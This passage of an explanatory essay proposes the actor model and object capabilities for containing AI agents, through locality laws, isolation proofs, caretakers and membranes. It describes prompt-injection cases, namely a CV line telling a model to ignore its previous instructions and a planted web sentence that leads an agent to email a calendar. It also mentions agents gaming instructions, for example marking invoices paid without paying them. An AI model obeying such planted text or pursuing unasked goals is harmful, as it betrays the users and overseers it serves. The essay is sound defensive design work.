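# The actor model of concurrency as a way to constrain AI agents

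## What is the actor model, and why consider it for AI agents?

The actor model is a way of organising programs in which many things happen at once. It divides a program into actors, each of which keeps its data private. An actor can affect another only by sending it a message, and only if it holds that actor's address. Hewitt, Bishop and Steiger proposed the model as a foundation for AI programs in *A Universal Modular ACTOR Formalism for Artificial Intelligence* (1973), but it found most of its use in other software that has to serve many requests at the same time.

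AI agents have brought the actor model back to its first subject, artificial intelligence. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a search engine, a company database or another agent. Such a program reads material written by strangers, makes mistakes, and sometimes works towards something nobody asked for. A rule that fixes what each agent can contact, whatever text its language model produces, would therefore be useful. Its usefulness is limited, however, because an agent can influence much that it cannot contact directly.

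### What an actor does

*Actor Model of Computation* (Hewitt, 2010) defines an actor by what it can do when it receives a message: send messages, create new actors, and determine how it will handle the next message. It does nothing between messages. Under the model's locality rule, an actor can use only addresses that it already had, that came in the message, or that belong to actors it has just created.

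An actor stores state by setting how it will handle the next message. One of Hewitt's examples is a bank account holding €6. Two withdrawal messages reach it at about the same time, one for €1 and one for €2. The actor takes one of them, checks the amount against the balance, and sets the reduced balance to use for the next message. Then it processes the other. The account ends at €3 in either order. No other part of the program can change the balance directly, and a part that lacks the account's address cannot send it a withdrawal message.

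The more common way to do several things at once is with threads, which Lee (2006), in *The problem with threads*, describes as "sequential processes that share memory". If two threads withdraw money from the same account, both may read a balance of €6. One subtracts €1 and writes down €5, the other subtracts €2 and writes down €4, and one withdrawal is lost. Programmers prevent this with locks, which make one thread wait while another uses the data. But two threads can each hold a lock that the other needs, and then both wait forever, which is called a deadlock. This happened to Lee's own research group, which wrote the core of Ptolemy II, a modelling program, in early 2000. Concurrency experts reviewed the code, the tests exercised all of it, and the program came into wide use. No problem appeared until the code deadlocked in April 2004, four years later.

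Lee writes that message passing can be just as unpredictable and hard to understand as threads. If the bank account had held €2 at the start, for example, the order in which the messages arrived would have determined which withdrawal failed, and the actor model does not specify that order.

For containing a program, though, actors are useful because they narrow the search for what changed the balance. When the balance is in shared memory, any code that can reach that memory might have changed it, and finding the code responsible can mean reading the whole program. When an actor holds the balance, only code with that actor's address could have directly sent it the message that led to the change.

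### Hewitt's society of experts

The 1973 paper came out of PLANNER, a project on embedding knowledge in procedures. The name "actor" comes from the stage, because each actor waits for its cue and then plays its part "according to a script". The paper proposed using this one kind of object for data structures, functions and processes. Hewitt and colleagues suggested that students imagine a cooperating society of "little men", each of whom can politely ask the others he knows to do some task.

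They also claimed that protection was an intrinsic property of actors, and at least as powerful as the security schemes of the day, including capabilities (unforgeable addresses that both name a resource and grant its use). They supported this with a short argument but no proof. In the same passage, they conceded that the most important unsolved issues were "those involving intent and trust", which is still true for AI agents.

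Three years later, *Viewing Control Structures as Patterns of Passing Messages* (Hewitt, 1976) explained what actors were for. AI research had mostly tried to model one very intelligent person. Hewitt wanted to supplement that approach with a "society of experts", in which each expert is itself a society, and so on down to primitive actors. This would make parallel work easier to introduce. The experts would also have to tell one another things that stay hidden inside a single mind, such as the justification for a statement or the reason for working on a task.

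In the same paper's terms, an actor has a script, which determines what it does with a message, and a finite set of acquaintances, the actors it directly "knows about". Acquaintance need not be mutual, so A may have C's address without C having A's. Hewitt ruled out "action at a distance" and any "global state" that all actors share.

Gul Agha, who developed much of the later theory of actors, notes in *Concurrent Object Oriented Programming* that "actor" first described reasoning agents and gradually came to mean a model of concurrency.

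### Fitting an AI agent to the model

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus software that equips it with tools for taking actions at its own discretion. The system may also contain sub-agents and software to coordinate them. Such agents resemble actors, and Squishy Computer's newsletter essay *Agents are actors* equates the two. An agent receives a message, updates its context, may start other agents, and produces messages in response.

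Take an agent that handles a company's incoming invoices.

- Its private state is its context, the running text of instructions, messages and results from which the language model picks each next step, together with any memory it keeps between sessions. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) treats the context in just this way, as the agent's state.
- An email from a supplier is a message in. A database query is a message out, and the result is another message in.
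- If the agent starts a sub-agent to read a long contract, it has created an actor.
- The mailbox, the database and the sub-agent are its acquaintances, since those are what it can call.

Technical descriptions of agents resemble the actor model. *CoAgent* (2026) describes several agents working at once, each with a private context that only grows. Tool calls are "the sole channel" through which an agent can see or change anything shared. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) formally defines an agent as a language model, a set of tools and a memory, and treats a message from one agent to another as an action in its own right. Some frameworks already work by passing messages. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) gives AutoGen as an example and calls the actor model's relevance "direct".

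The actor model fits AI agents less closely in two places. The first is shared state outside the agents, such as files, database tables and documents that several agents can change. *CoAgent* describes how one agent can read a value and keep acting on it after another agent has changed it. Threads that share memory have the same problem. An actor system can deal with it by making the file an actor too, with its own address and its own rules about which requests to accept. This takes work, but the model allows it.

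The script is a harder problem. *Paradigm Regained*, by Miller and Shapiro, uses a close relative of the actor model in which an object reacts to an incoming message "only according to his code". A programmer can read the bank account's code and confirm that no deposit will ever trigger a payment to a stranger. The account's behaviour changes from one message to the next, but only in ways the code provides for.

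The invoice agent also has a fixed script, if the trained model and the software around it count as one. But that script amounts to little more than "continue this text sensibly", so the agent's next action depends on everything it has read so far, including any sentence in an invoice. In practice, the agent is something like an actor whose script is to run any program it receives in a message.

Formally, this breaks nothing, because the locality rule doesn't depend on what a script contains, but it does make the actor's effects harder to predict. Miller and Shapiro describe two ways of working out what a program might come to affect. An analyst can look only at who has access to what, which amounts to assuming that every program is hostile, or can also consider how some of the programs behave and get a tighter bound. A language model's behaviour is rarely reliable enough to use in this way,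 so the safe assumption is that the invoice agent may send any message it can compose to any address it holds. The analyst can still tighten the bound by considering the behaviour of the ordinary actors around it, whose code people can inspect.

### Attack, error and unintended goals

An agent can do harm because an outsider attacks it, because it makes a mistake, or because the model pursues a goal nobody intended. The invoice agent might pay a fraudster who planted instructions in an email. It might misread a date and pay the same bill twice. If told to clear the backlog, it might mark every invoice as paid without paying any.

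NIST groups the threats slightly differently. It lists attacks during training or use, backdoors deliberately placed in a model, and uncompromised models that still pose a threat, for example because they game their instructions or pursue misaligned objectives. It has no separate category for plain error, which deserves one here because a mistaken deletion can lose as much data as a malicious one.

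Prompt injection is the attack most particular to language models. The model follows text in the material it reads as if it were an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. This can work because current models enforce no boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt.

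Databases once had a similar weakness, and programmers fixed it by separating commands from data. David C doubts that language models can ever be fixed the same way, since they only predict the next piece of text from the text so far. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (August 2026) still reported prompt injection as the top-ranked security risk for generative AI.

Developers can address each of these causes within the AI model by training it to give less weight to instructions that appear in data, making it more accurate, or trying to give it better goals. Each remedy works on only one cause and makes failure less likely but still possible. A limit outside the model is attractive because it does not depend on the cause. If the invoice agent has no route to the payroll system, it cannot affect that system, whether it is following the fraudster's instruction, misreading a date or pursuing an unwanted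 scheme, and developers do not have to predict which of these will happen.

David C recommends "deterministic (non-LLM) safeguards" for this reason. He suggests assessing the risk by assuming that a successful injection is as bad as giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools. On that assumption, giving the agent fewer tools reduces the risk. He also cites a rule of thumb from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model handling material from some party should have no more privileges than that party. Under this rule, an agent that reads email from strangers would hold no address for anything a stranger should not use.

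Of the three causes, the protection is strongest against mistakes, because an agent that has made a mistake does not look for a way around the barrier. An attacker will look for one, and so might a capable model with a goal of its own, which can keep trying from the inside. A barrier that is enough to contain mistakes could therefore be too weak to stop either of them. And no list of addresses, however short, stops the invoice agent from paying a convincing fake invoice through the payment tool it is supposed to use.

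### Touching a resource and affecting it

Most programs today run with ambient authority instead of starting from a short list of addresses. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines ambient authority as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". The paper compares it to a world where doors have no keys and open when the right sort of person walks up to them.

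Miller and Shapiro give the example of Solitaire, a card game that needs only a window, the player's clicks and perhaps one file for saving. On an ordinary computer, though, it runs with all of the player's permissions and could read all of their email. An AI agent that someone starts from their own account usually has all of that person's permissions too. Rewriting the agent as an actor achieves little unless someone also removes the permissions it inherits from the account.

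Enforcing the limit also depends on the trusted computing base, the part of a system that has to work correctly for the system to be secure. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) describes it as a small amount of software and hardware, set apart from a much larger amount "that can misbehave without affecting security". A failure in an untrusted part may make the system refuse legitimate access, but it should never make the system grant access it should have refused.

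In an actor system for AI agents, the trusted part includes the runtime (the software that delivers messages and keeps the actors' data apart), the machine and operating system underneath it, and any actor that guards a resource. The language model is in the larger, untrusted part. This is a big part of the appeal, since people can inspect and test a runtime in ways that are not yet possible for a large language model.

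The trusted part directly enforces permission, meaning what a component may itself invoke. Miller and Shapiro distinguish this from authority, which covers every effect a component can cause, including effects it causes through others. In their example, Alice may read a password file and Bob may not, but Alice can talk to Bob and sends him copies of the text. Bob still has no permission to read the file, but he has the authority to read it, and neither of them has broken a rule of the system.

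The invoice agent may be in Bob's position. Suppose it doesn't have the bank's address but has the address of a payments agent that can reach the bank. An auditor can list the invoice agent's exact permissions by listing the addresses it holds. But its authority over the company's money depends on what the payments agent does with a request and, if the payments agent is also a language model, on how the request is worded.

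## What does message-passing isolation rule out?

Any message may bring the invoice agent a new address, so a list of the addresses it holds today can be out of date after the next message. An auditor therefore needs a limit on which addresses the agent could ever hold. Hewitt and Baker (1977), in *Laws for Communicating Parallel Processes*, set out laws from which such a limit follows. They justified these laws by physical intuition and called them "falsifiable assertions" about computations in nature. In a software system, the laws are requirements that the runtime must enforce.

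### The locality laws

In this theory, an event is the arrival of one message at one actor, called the event's target. Sending a message is not an event. When the message arrives, the target follows its script and may send more messages. If one of those arrives, its arrival is a new event, activated by the first. An event can activate several others, but each event has only one activator, except the initial events that start the computation, which have none.

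Each actor receives messages one at a time, so its history has a definite order even though the system has no global clock. At each point in that history, the actor has a finite list of acquaintances, which Hewitt and Baker call a vector. It may add any address contained in a message and drop an address at any time.

The participants in an event are:

- the target;
- the target's acquaintances;
- any actor whose address is in the message;
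- any actor that the target creates during the event.

Suppose that an event E activates a later event E′. Two conditions must then hold:

1. E′ has one of E's participants as its target.
2. Any address in the message of E′ belongs to one of E's participants.

Condition 1 limits which actors an actor can send messages to, and condition 2 limits which addresses it can pass on. A further rule requires a new actor's first acquaintances to all be participants in the event that created it. An agent therefore can't get around the limits by creating a sub-agent that starts with addresses the agent itself lacks.

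These laws rule out broadcasting, in which an actor sends a message to every actor in the system. Hewitt and Baker exclude it because "every actor" has no definite meaning in their model. Actors keep creating other actors, and the system has no global state, so nobody could list them all at any given moment. An actor can still send the same message to all its acquaintances. But an attacker who takes over an agent can't message every actor in the system to find one that handles payments.

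### Why separate groups stay separate

In *Actors and Continuous Functionals*, Hewitt and Baker (1977) proposed using the laws to study information flow. They suggested that the right constraints at the start of a computation could eliminate unwanted paths for information later.

A system of actors can be drawn as a graph in which each actor is a point and an arrow runs from A to B if A holds B's address, or if a message containing B's address is on its way to A. In both cases, Plyukhin and Agha (2021) call B a "potential acquaintance" of A in *A Scalable Algorithm for Decentralized Actor Termination Detection*. They needed the definition to work out when a runtime can safely delete an actor, but it is just as important to an auditor.

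An auditor checking whether two agents are isolated needs to consider unprocessed messages as well as the addresses the agents hold. Suppose one agent sends another the address of a payment service, then drops the recipient's address before the message arrives. Neither agent now holds an address that connects it to the other, but the message will connect them when it arrives. *Actors* (Agha, 1985) accounts for this by defining a system's configuration as its actors together with its unprocessed messages.

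The actors fall into groups, where two actors are in the same group if a path of arrows joins them, whichever way the arrows point. Direction doesn't matter because an actor is a participant in its own events and can therefore put its own address in a message. If A holds B's address but B doesn't hold A's, A can send its own address to B in a single message.

To prove that no address ever passes from one group to another, we can give each group a colour and give every new actor its creator's colour. We then only need to show that the participants in any event all have the same colour.

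For an initial event, arrows join the target to its acquaintances and to every actor whose address is in the message, because a message that starts the computation counts as being in transit. The target and these actors therefore all have the same colour, and any actor the target creates takes that colour too.

Take a later event E, and suppose the claim holds for all the events before it. By the two conditions, the target of E and every actor whose address is in E's message were participants in the event that activated E, so they have the same colour. The target's other acquaintances also have its colour, because it kept them from the previous event in its own history, from its creation, or from the start of the computation. Any actors that the target creates during E have its colour too. All the participants in E therefore have the same colour, which completes the proof.

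An induction like this needs the events to come in some order, and it is not obvious that they do when many actors are working at once. Hewitt and Baker show that one can number the events of any actor computation 0, 1, 2 and so on, so that every event comes after the ones that led to it. There are usually many such numberings, and the proof works with any of them.

*Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) states the same result for a model of secure programming as "only connectivity begets connectivity". Miller describes the model's rules as essentially a restatement of Hewitt and Baker's.

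Like the locality rule, the proof doesn't depend on any actor's script, so it holds however long the system runs and however many sub-agents an agent creates. It also holds if the network is unreliable. Hewitt and Baker assume that every message eventually arrives, but a lost message can only keep an address from spreading.

This isolation depends on the groups being separate at the start, and whatever starts the system can easily connect them. Hewitt and Baker usually assume a single initial event for simplicity, though they allow for several. Two separate groups need at least two initial events, because a single event could start both only through an actor connected to both. In practice, that actor is likely to be a launcher program that creates all the agents. The groups become separate only once the launcher has discarded its addresses for actors in them, and only if it hasn't left its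 own address with both groups.

### An office with seven actors

In a hypothetical office system, an AI planner holds the addresses of a web reader, a calendar, a file store and a mail sender. A separate AI accounts agent is the only actor that holds the address of a payment service. Neither agent holds the other's address.

If these seven components shared memory with no further protection, each could overwrite the data of the other six, giving 7 × 6 = 42 ordered pairs in which one component could interfere with another. Agha complained that shared variables provide no mechanism for protecting data against "arbitrary and improper operations".

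Under the locality rule there are 5 links at the start, four from the planner and one from the accounts agent. Suppose every actor then spreads addresses as widely as it can. The planner sends each of its four acquaintances the planner's own address and the addresses of the other three. Each actor in the group then holds the addresses of the other four, which makes 5 × 4 = 20 links. The accounts agent sends its own address to the payment service, which makes 2 links in that group. The total is 22, and by the proof it can never rise further. The remaining 20 possible links would cross between the groups, such as one from the web reader to the payment service.

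The bound has more effect in a system with many small groups. A hundred copies of the planner's group would contain 500 actors and 249,500 ordered pairs, of which at most 2,000 could become links. But sharing a single actor can undo this. If the hundred planners all used the same calendar, all 401 actors would be in one group, and the bound would allow all 160,400 possible links.

An auditor has to look at what the shared calendar does to get a better bound for it. Miller points out that when two parts of a system are almost separate, they can become further connected only through the decisions of the actors that bridge them. A calendar is ordinary code, so a programmer can check that it answers requests with dates and never passes on an address. A programmer could not get the same assurance about a bridge run by a language model.

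### From contact to influence

The figure of 22 applies if the planner gives out every address it holds, which it has little reason to do. In ordinary use it sends requests and waits for answers. Hewitt and Baker describe a request as including the address of the actor that should receive the reply. So when the planner asks the web reader to fetch a page, it gives the web reader its own address.

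Once the planner has sent one such request to each of its four acquaintances, and the accounts agent has sent one to the payment service, the office has 10 links. If the software around the planner's language model never puts any other address in a message, the number of links stays at 10, and the web reader never gets the mail sender's address.

The web reader can still affect the mail sender, in three steps:

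1. The planner asks the web reader for a supplier's delivery times and includes its own address for the reply.
2. The web reader replies with the text of the supplier's page, in which someone has planted a sentence asking for a copy of this week's calendar by email.
3. The planner's language model takes the sentence as part of its task, and the planner asks the mail sender to send the calendar.

Each message satisfies both conditions. The web reader has contacted only the planner, but its reply led to the email.

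The same route through the planner connects every pair of actors, so each of the five can influence the other four. Before the first request, only the planner could influence the others, because they held no addresses. Including a reply address in a request lets the recipient influence the planner in turn. If the planner only sent documents to the file store to keep, and never included a reply address, the file store could not influence anything.

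| How the seven components interact | Pairs with direct contact | Pairs where one could influence the other |
|---|---|---|
| Messages with no reply address | 5 | 5 |
| Requests that carry only the requester's own address | 10 | 22 |
| Every actor spreads every address it can | 22 | 22 |
| Shared memory with no further protection | 42 | 42 |

When every actor spreads addresses freely, the bound on direct contact is the same as the bound on influence, because a chain of actors that can pass on an effect can also pass on an address. The bounds differ when some actors withhold addresses. In this office, withholding them cuts the direct contacts from 22 to 10 but does not change the bound on influence.

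Miller therefore calls it unsafe to judge a policy by permissions alone, since that can miss indirect access. He considers it intractable to work out exactly what an actor will be able to influence, because that depends on how all the programs behave. A bound based on the arrows alone is safe but rejects many harmless arrangements, so he prefers a tighter bound that also considers how some actors behave. In the office, for example, the mail sender's code could block email to anyone outside the company. The web reader could then still cause an email to be sent, but only to someone inside the company.

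Between the two groups, however, influence is limited as strictly as contact. An event can depend only on the event that activated it, on earlier events at the same actor, and on whatever those events depended on. All of these events stay within the same colour. Nothing that happens in the planner's group can therefore affect the payment service through messages, even through intermediaries, which an ordinary ban on direct contact would not guarantee.

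### When the reply goes to a third actor

The reply address in a request doesn't have to belong to the actor that sent it. Hewitt and Baker use this to divide up a calculation in which an actor F has to compute h(g₁(x), g₂(x)). F creates an actor H, then requests g₁(x) from G₁ and g₂(x) from G₂, giving H as the reply address in both. H waits for both results, combines them with h and sends off the answer.

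This exchange obeys the locality rule, even though G₁ sends a message to H, an actor it had never been in contact with. F created H, so H was a participant in F's event, and condition 2 allows F to include H's address in its requests. When the request reaches G₁, the address in it makes H a participant in that event as well, and condition 1 allows G₁ to send H the result. The proof needs no special case for reply addresses, because sending one introduces an actor in the same way as sending any other address.

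However, it changes the count of 10. Suppose the planner asks the web reader to fetch a long contract and send it straight to the file store, so that the planner doesn't have to copy it. The web reader now holds the file store's address, and the office has 11 links. The laws don't make a reply address expire after one reply. If the file store accepts requests to delete documents, the web reader can still send the file store a delete request next week.

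The file store may not be able to tell that the request came from the web reader. An event in Hewitt and Baker's theory has a target and a message but no sender, so a recipient learns who sent a message only if the message includes that information. In their example, H tells the two results apart by a label, 1 or 2, in each reply, but G₁ could falsely label its reply 2. An auditor should therefore treat every reply address as a grant of access. The planner could grant less by creating an actor that stores one document and ignores every later message, which is a form of attenuation (handing over a weaker version of a power).

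The planner could not name the payment service as the reply address, because it doesn't hold that address. It could write the words "payment service" in a message, but the web reader couldn't use that text to send anything.

### What the proof takes for granted

The proof assumes that actors cannot forge addresses. If an actor could guess or construct an address, it could reach an actor in another group without an introduction, and both conditions would fail. Hewitt calls the ability to synthesise addresses a "delicate point" in the model and suggests encryption and specially marked memory as ways to prevent it.

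It also assumes that actors share no state. Miller and Shapiro exclude Java and Smalltalk from their model because both languages have variables that different objects can change without sending one another a message. If the planner and the accounts agent could both write to such a variable, they could influence each other with no arrow between them. Drawing the variable as an eighth actor would make the picture accurate, but it would also connect the two groups. Miller and Shapiro also leave out covert channels, such as signalling through the timing of actions.

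The assumption most likely to fail in the office is that every resource can be reached only as an actor. In Miller and Shapiro's model, a program can affect the outside world only by sending a message to a device whose address it holds. But a payment service probably has a web address, and the web reader may be able to send requests to any web address. If so, the web reader has a route to the payment service that isn't in the drawing. Adding the internet as an actor would put all seven components in one group, and the bound would permit all 42 pairs. The protection would then depend on how the web reader or the payment service behaves, such as whether the payment service refuses requests from anyone but the accounts agent.

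People can connect the groups in the same way. Plyukhin and Agha call an actor a receptionist once its address has reached someone outside the system, and they assume that any outsider might then obtain it. If a manager gives tasks to both the planner and the accounts agent, both are receptionists, and the manager connects them. The planner could have the mail sender email the manager about an urgent bill. If the manager forwards the email to the accounts agent, the planner has influenced the payment service.

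## When does holding an address count as permission?

The proof that separate groups stay separate assumes that no actor can make up an address. The actor model doesn't guarantee this by itself. In his 2010 account, Hewitt describes addresses as unforgeable, but his first example of a system that fits the model is email, where the actor addresses are email addresses, which anyone can type.

Web addresses have the same weakness. Suppose the payment service gives each invoice a web address ending in the invoice number, and someone sends the accounts agent the one ending in 1041. The agent can change the last digit and try 1042. If the service acts on any request that reaches it, the agent now has access to an invoice whose address nobody gave it. Web services usually prevent this by also requiring a password or checking an account. The address then only identifies the invoice, and the permission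 comes from the password or account.

Holding an address counts as permission when actors cannot forge addresses and have no ambient authority, meaning power that nobody gave them. Under these conditions, the address is a capability.

### Making addresses hard to forge

Within one machine, the programming language or the hardware can prevent programs from forging addresses. C++ doesn't prevent it, because it lets a program turn any integer into a memory address, which Java does not allow. Preventing forgery between machines is harder because an address has to travel as a string of bits, and any program can write bits. The usual solution is to make the string too long to guess.

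Miller describes how this works in E, a programming language for machines that don't trust one another. Each actor reachable from outside gets a large random number, and knowing that number is enough to gain access to the actor. Miller calls it a Swiss number, after the Swiss bank accounts of popular legend. Suppose the planner, the web reader and the mail sender run on three different machines, and the planner gives the web reader the mail sender's address.

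1. The planner's machine sends the web reader's machine the mail sender's Swiss number, a fingerprint of the mail machine's public key, and some hints about where to find that machine on the network.
2. The web reader's machine contacts a machine that may be the right one, compares its key with the fingerprint, and makes it prove that it holds the matching private key.
3. Only then does the web reader's machine reveal the Swiss number, over an encrypted connection.

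The fingerprint keeps an impostor from posing as the mail sender, and the number keeps out actors that nobody introduced. If the second and third steps were swapped, an impostor could collect the number and use it.

Many web services already use something similar: random tokens such as those of OAuth, a common standard for letting one service act on another. Karp and Miller (2026) discussed these tokens online in *Comparing capability systems*. Karp noted that a holder gets a weaker token by exchanging the original for a new one. Miller replied that the access-control model is separate from the technology used to implement it, so the presence of random tokens doesn't show what kind of access control a system has.

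An unguessable address is still text, and anyone who reads it in a log or an email can use it. An AI agent could leak an address this way, because it may copy any text in its context into a message. Operating systems use a technique that could help. A program refers to an open file by a small number, such as 3, and the system looks up the file in a table that the program can't change. If the runtime kept the planner's addresses in such a table, the language model would need to see only a label like "mail", which would be useless to anyone without the planner's table.

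### Removing ambient authority

Unforgeable addresses achieve little if an actor can reach the same resources without them. Miller illustrates this with two Unix commands that copy a file. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives the copying program two file names, and the program opens the files itself. It needs access to all of the user's files because the user might name any of them. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's command shell opens the two files and gives the program direct access to them. The program needs no other access, although on an ordinary Unix system it still runs with all of the user's permissions.

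The same problem can arise when new code enters a running system. Miller uses the term "magic name" for a word in a program that gives access to something the code that loaded the program didn't supply. Some of Java's built-in classes work this way, because they carry authority and the loading code can't withhold them. He therefore requires what he calls loader isolation, under which a new actor starts with no access beyond the addresses its creator gives it. If the office runtime let any actor open a network connection by calling a built-in function, the planner's short list of addresses would do little to limit its access.

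### Hewitt's guardian and the fake container

The holder of such an address can send the actor any message. In *Protection and Synchronization in Actor Systems*, Hewitt (1974) proposed a finer control, which he called encasing. The owner of a vulnerable actor puts a guardian in front of it, gives out the guardian's address and keeps the actor's own address private. The guardian checks each request before passing it on, and the check can be any procedure a programmer can write. A guardian for the mail sender could check the recipient or count how many emails have gone out that day.

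Hewitt's main example is a pair of actors, seal and unseal, based on work by James Morris. Sealing an actor puts it in a container that anyone may carry around, but only someone with the matching unseal should be able to get it out. His first version works like this:

1. Creating the pair also creates a password, which is itself a new actor, so nobody else can make a copy of it.
2. Seal produces a container that hands over its contents to anyone who sends it the password.
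3. Unseal accepts any container and sends it the password.

Hewitt then describes an attack that breaks this version. An attacker has a real container but not unseal. The attacker builds a fake container with the real one inside and leaves it where a legitimate user will find it. When the user tries to unseal the fake, unseal sends it the password. The fake passes the password to the real container and gets the contents. The attack works because unseal sends the password to an actor it has not checked, so the attacker doesn't need to forge or guess anything.

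In the repaired version, every actor has an archetype, an unforgeable mark that identifies its kind of behaviour. Unseal checks that an actor has the archetype of a real container before sending it the password. The attacker can name the fake's archetype "sealed-container", but in the attacker's program that name refers to a different archetype, so the check fails. A real container from another seal-and-unseal pair would pass the check, but this is harmless because its code only compares the password with its own and refuses. E's protocol similarly checks the mail machine's key before revealing the Swiss number.

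Hewitt also claimed that programmers could easily build mutually suspicious subsystems "guaranteed to confine the information entrusted to them", but the paper includes no construction or proof of this. Even for sealing, he wrote only that he would like to prove that a sealed actor is inaccessible without its unseal. He listed intent and trust as unsolved, as he and his colleagues had in 1973, and added that a protected subsystem should be able to justify its answers. A guardian can check that an email is going to the warehouse, but it cannot check whether the planner has a good reason to send it.

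### Miller's object-capability model

Miller's object-capability model combines the locality laws with the two conditions above. He states the laws as the only four ways an actor can come to hold another's address: it had the address when the system started, created the other actor, got the address from its own creator, or received it from an actor that held both their addresses. An investigator who finds that the web reader holds the mail sender's address therefore has only four explanations to check.

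An actor that introduces two others must therefore hold both addresses. Many access systems require less. In those that Saltzer and Schroeder called discretionary in 1975, whoever creates a file may let anyone else use it. In Miller's model, the planner could create a sub-agent but could not share it with the accounts agent, because the planner cannot reach that agent.

Miller also points out that permission depends on how one describes a system, while authority does not. Suppose the web reader holds only the address of a guardian that forwards emails to the warehouse. If the guardian counts as an ordinary actor, the web reader has permission to message the guardian and, through it, authority to email the warehouse. If the guardian counts as part of the platform, the web reader has permission to email the warehouse. The web reader can cause the same emails to be sent under either description.

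The aim is least authority, giving each program only the authority its job requires. The job may change as the program runs, so a list of permissions fixed at the start tends to be too generous or too restrictive. Sending an address with a request avoids some of this problem. In CapDesk, a desktop system built in E, picking a file in the "open" window gives the program access to that file, without a separate security question. Software built on this model can still be insecure. David Wagner and E. Dean Tribble reviewed the security of a browser built on the same foundations, and Miller reports that they found many vulnerabilities.

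### When access depends on timing

Hewitt regarded synchronisation, which keeps simultaneous actions from interfering, as protection that varies with time. His example is a database of aircraft records that many programs read and some update. Tony Hoare's published solution used a monitor, a module that lets in one process at a time. Each reader calls one procedure before reading and another afterwards so that the monitor can count the readers. But a program that calls the second procedure without the first can make the count negative. Hewitt put the database inside a guardian that does the counting itself, so callers can't get the order wrong.

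In *Guardians for Concurrent Systems*, Hewitt and Attardi (1980) gave the name "absolute containment" to the property that users of a shared resource never act on it directly. They thought it unreasonable to expect every user to know the rules for using the resource safely.

Miller bases his thesis on the connection between access control, which is mostly about who can do what to which object, and concurrency control, which is mostly about when things can happen. Both are meant to allow useful interactions and block destructive ones, and in an actor system both kinds of interaction happen through messages sent to addresses.

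He gives a case that neither field can handle alone. Suppose the planner tells the mail sender to refuse outside recipients, and then gives the web reader the mail sender's address. That order is safe, but many systems only guarantee the order of messages from a single sender, and the actor model doesn't guarantee even that. The web reader's first request could therefore reach the mail sender before the planner's restriction does. The mail sender could then email an outsider, which the planner meant to forbid, even though every actor followed the access rules.

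E prevents this by weakening the address that the planner passes on. Messages the web reader sends with it can arrive only after everything the planner had sent to the same address before passing it on. Miller chose this rule over the next stronger standard guarantee, which would preserve the order of causes and effects across the whole system, because cryptography cannot enforce that guarantee between machines that distrust each other.

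### Lending out the mail sender

Suppose the planner assigns the web reader to email each day's delivery times directly to the warehouse. If the planner simply passes on the mail sender's address, the web reader can email anyone about anything for as long as the system runs.

Attenuation solves part of the problem. The planner creates a filtering forwarder, a small actor made of ordinary code that holds the mail sender's address. The forwarder passes on emails to the warehouse and drops the rest. The planner gives the web reader the forwarder's address.

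This restricts the web reader but not the planner, which still has the full address. A planted sentence on a supplier's page could still lead the planner to email an outsider. To prevent that, the launcher would have to put a forwarder between the planner and the mail sender when it sets up the office, and give the planner the forwarder's address instead of the mail sender's.

The web reader can still use the forwarder next year. Miller's remedy is the caretaker, a revocable forwarder that David Redell described in 1974:

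1. The planner creates a switch, which starts in the "on" position, together with a caretaker and a gate that can both reach it.
2. The planner gives the caretaker's address to the web reader and keeps the gate.
3. When a request arrives, the caretaker looks at the switch. If it is on, the caretaker passes the request to the mail sender. If it is off, the caretaker returns an error.
4. To end the arrangement, the planner tells the gate to turn the switch off.

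The web reader keeps the caretaker's address but no longer gets anything from it. Cutting off access doesn't undo emails that have already been sent.

A careless mail sender can let the web reader bypass the caretaker. The web reader includes its own address in its request so that the mail sender can reply. If the mail sender replies with a receipt that contains the mail sender's address, perhaps so that the web reader can ask about delivery later, the web reader can then write to the mail sender directly, even when the caretaker's switch is off.

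Miller's membrane closes this gap by putting a caretaker around every address that crosses it in either direction. One switch controls all the caretakers. The mail sender receives a wrapped reply address with the web reader's request, and the web reader receives a wrapped version of the mail sender's address with the receipt. If a message sent through a wrapped address contains more addresses, the membrane wraps those too. When the planner turns off the switch, all the wrapped addresses stop working at once, even if the web reader and the mail sender both try to keep using them.

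A membrane controls only what passes through it. If the web reader and the mail sender can also both reach the file store, they might exchange addresses there. Miller's membrane also lets plain data through unwrapped, because nobody can make a recipient forget a fact, so an address that works as text, such as a secret web address, could pass through unwrapped too.

Revocation is also less reliable across a network. Most messages can fail safely, since an address that never arrives gives nobody access, but if an order to turn off the switch is lost, the access remains. If the planner runs the caretaker on its own machine, it can be confident that the order will arrive, but every email then has to pass through that machine. If the caretaker runs on the mail sender's machine, Miller suggests a dead man's switch, which turns itself off after losing contact with the planner for a set time. The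 web reader's unwanted access can then last no longer than that time.

### Can anyone take a capability back?

Critics long argued that capability systems could not support revocation, a claim Miller and colleagues call the Irrevocability Myth. Miller and Shapiro quote a 2001 paper by Chander, Dean and Mitchell, which states that with unforgeable references "delegation is trivial, and revocation is infeasible". The criticism has some merit, because a capability gives its holder full and permanent use of an actor, and the model has no operation for removing an address from another actor's memory.

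Miller and Shapiro answer with the caretaker, which was 27 years old when that paper appeared. They trace the disagreement to whether each side counts permissions or authority. If only permissions count, nothing changes when the planner turns off the switch. The web reader never had permission to use the mail sender, so there was nothing to revoke, and it still has permission to use the caretaker. If authority counts, turning off the switch does make a difference, because the web reader can no longer cause emails to be sent.

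The reply is convincing, but it requires the planner to think ahead, because creating a caretaker won't help once the planner has given out the mail sender's real address. Caretakers also make a system harder to audit. Karger and Herbert proposed in 1984 that a security officer should be able to list everyone with access to a compromised object. Miller and Shapiro note that a list based on permissions would omit anyone who reaches the object through a caretaker, so it would be least informative where people had used caretakers to limit access.

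### Confining a program from a stranger

The other long-standing objection was about confinement, a problem Butler Lampson described in 1973. A customer wants to run someone else's program on private data without letting the program send the data back to its maker. Miller and Shapiro compare this to buying a pocket calculator before wireless. The buyer might doubt its arithmetic but could see that it had no wires to send data out.

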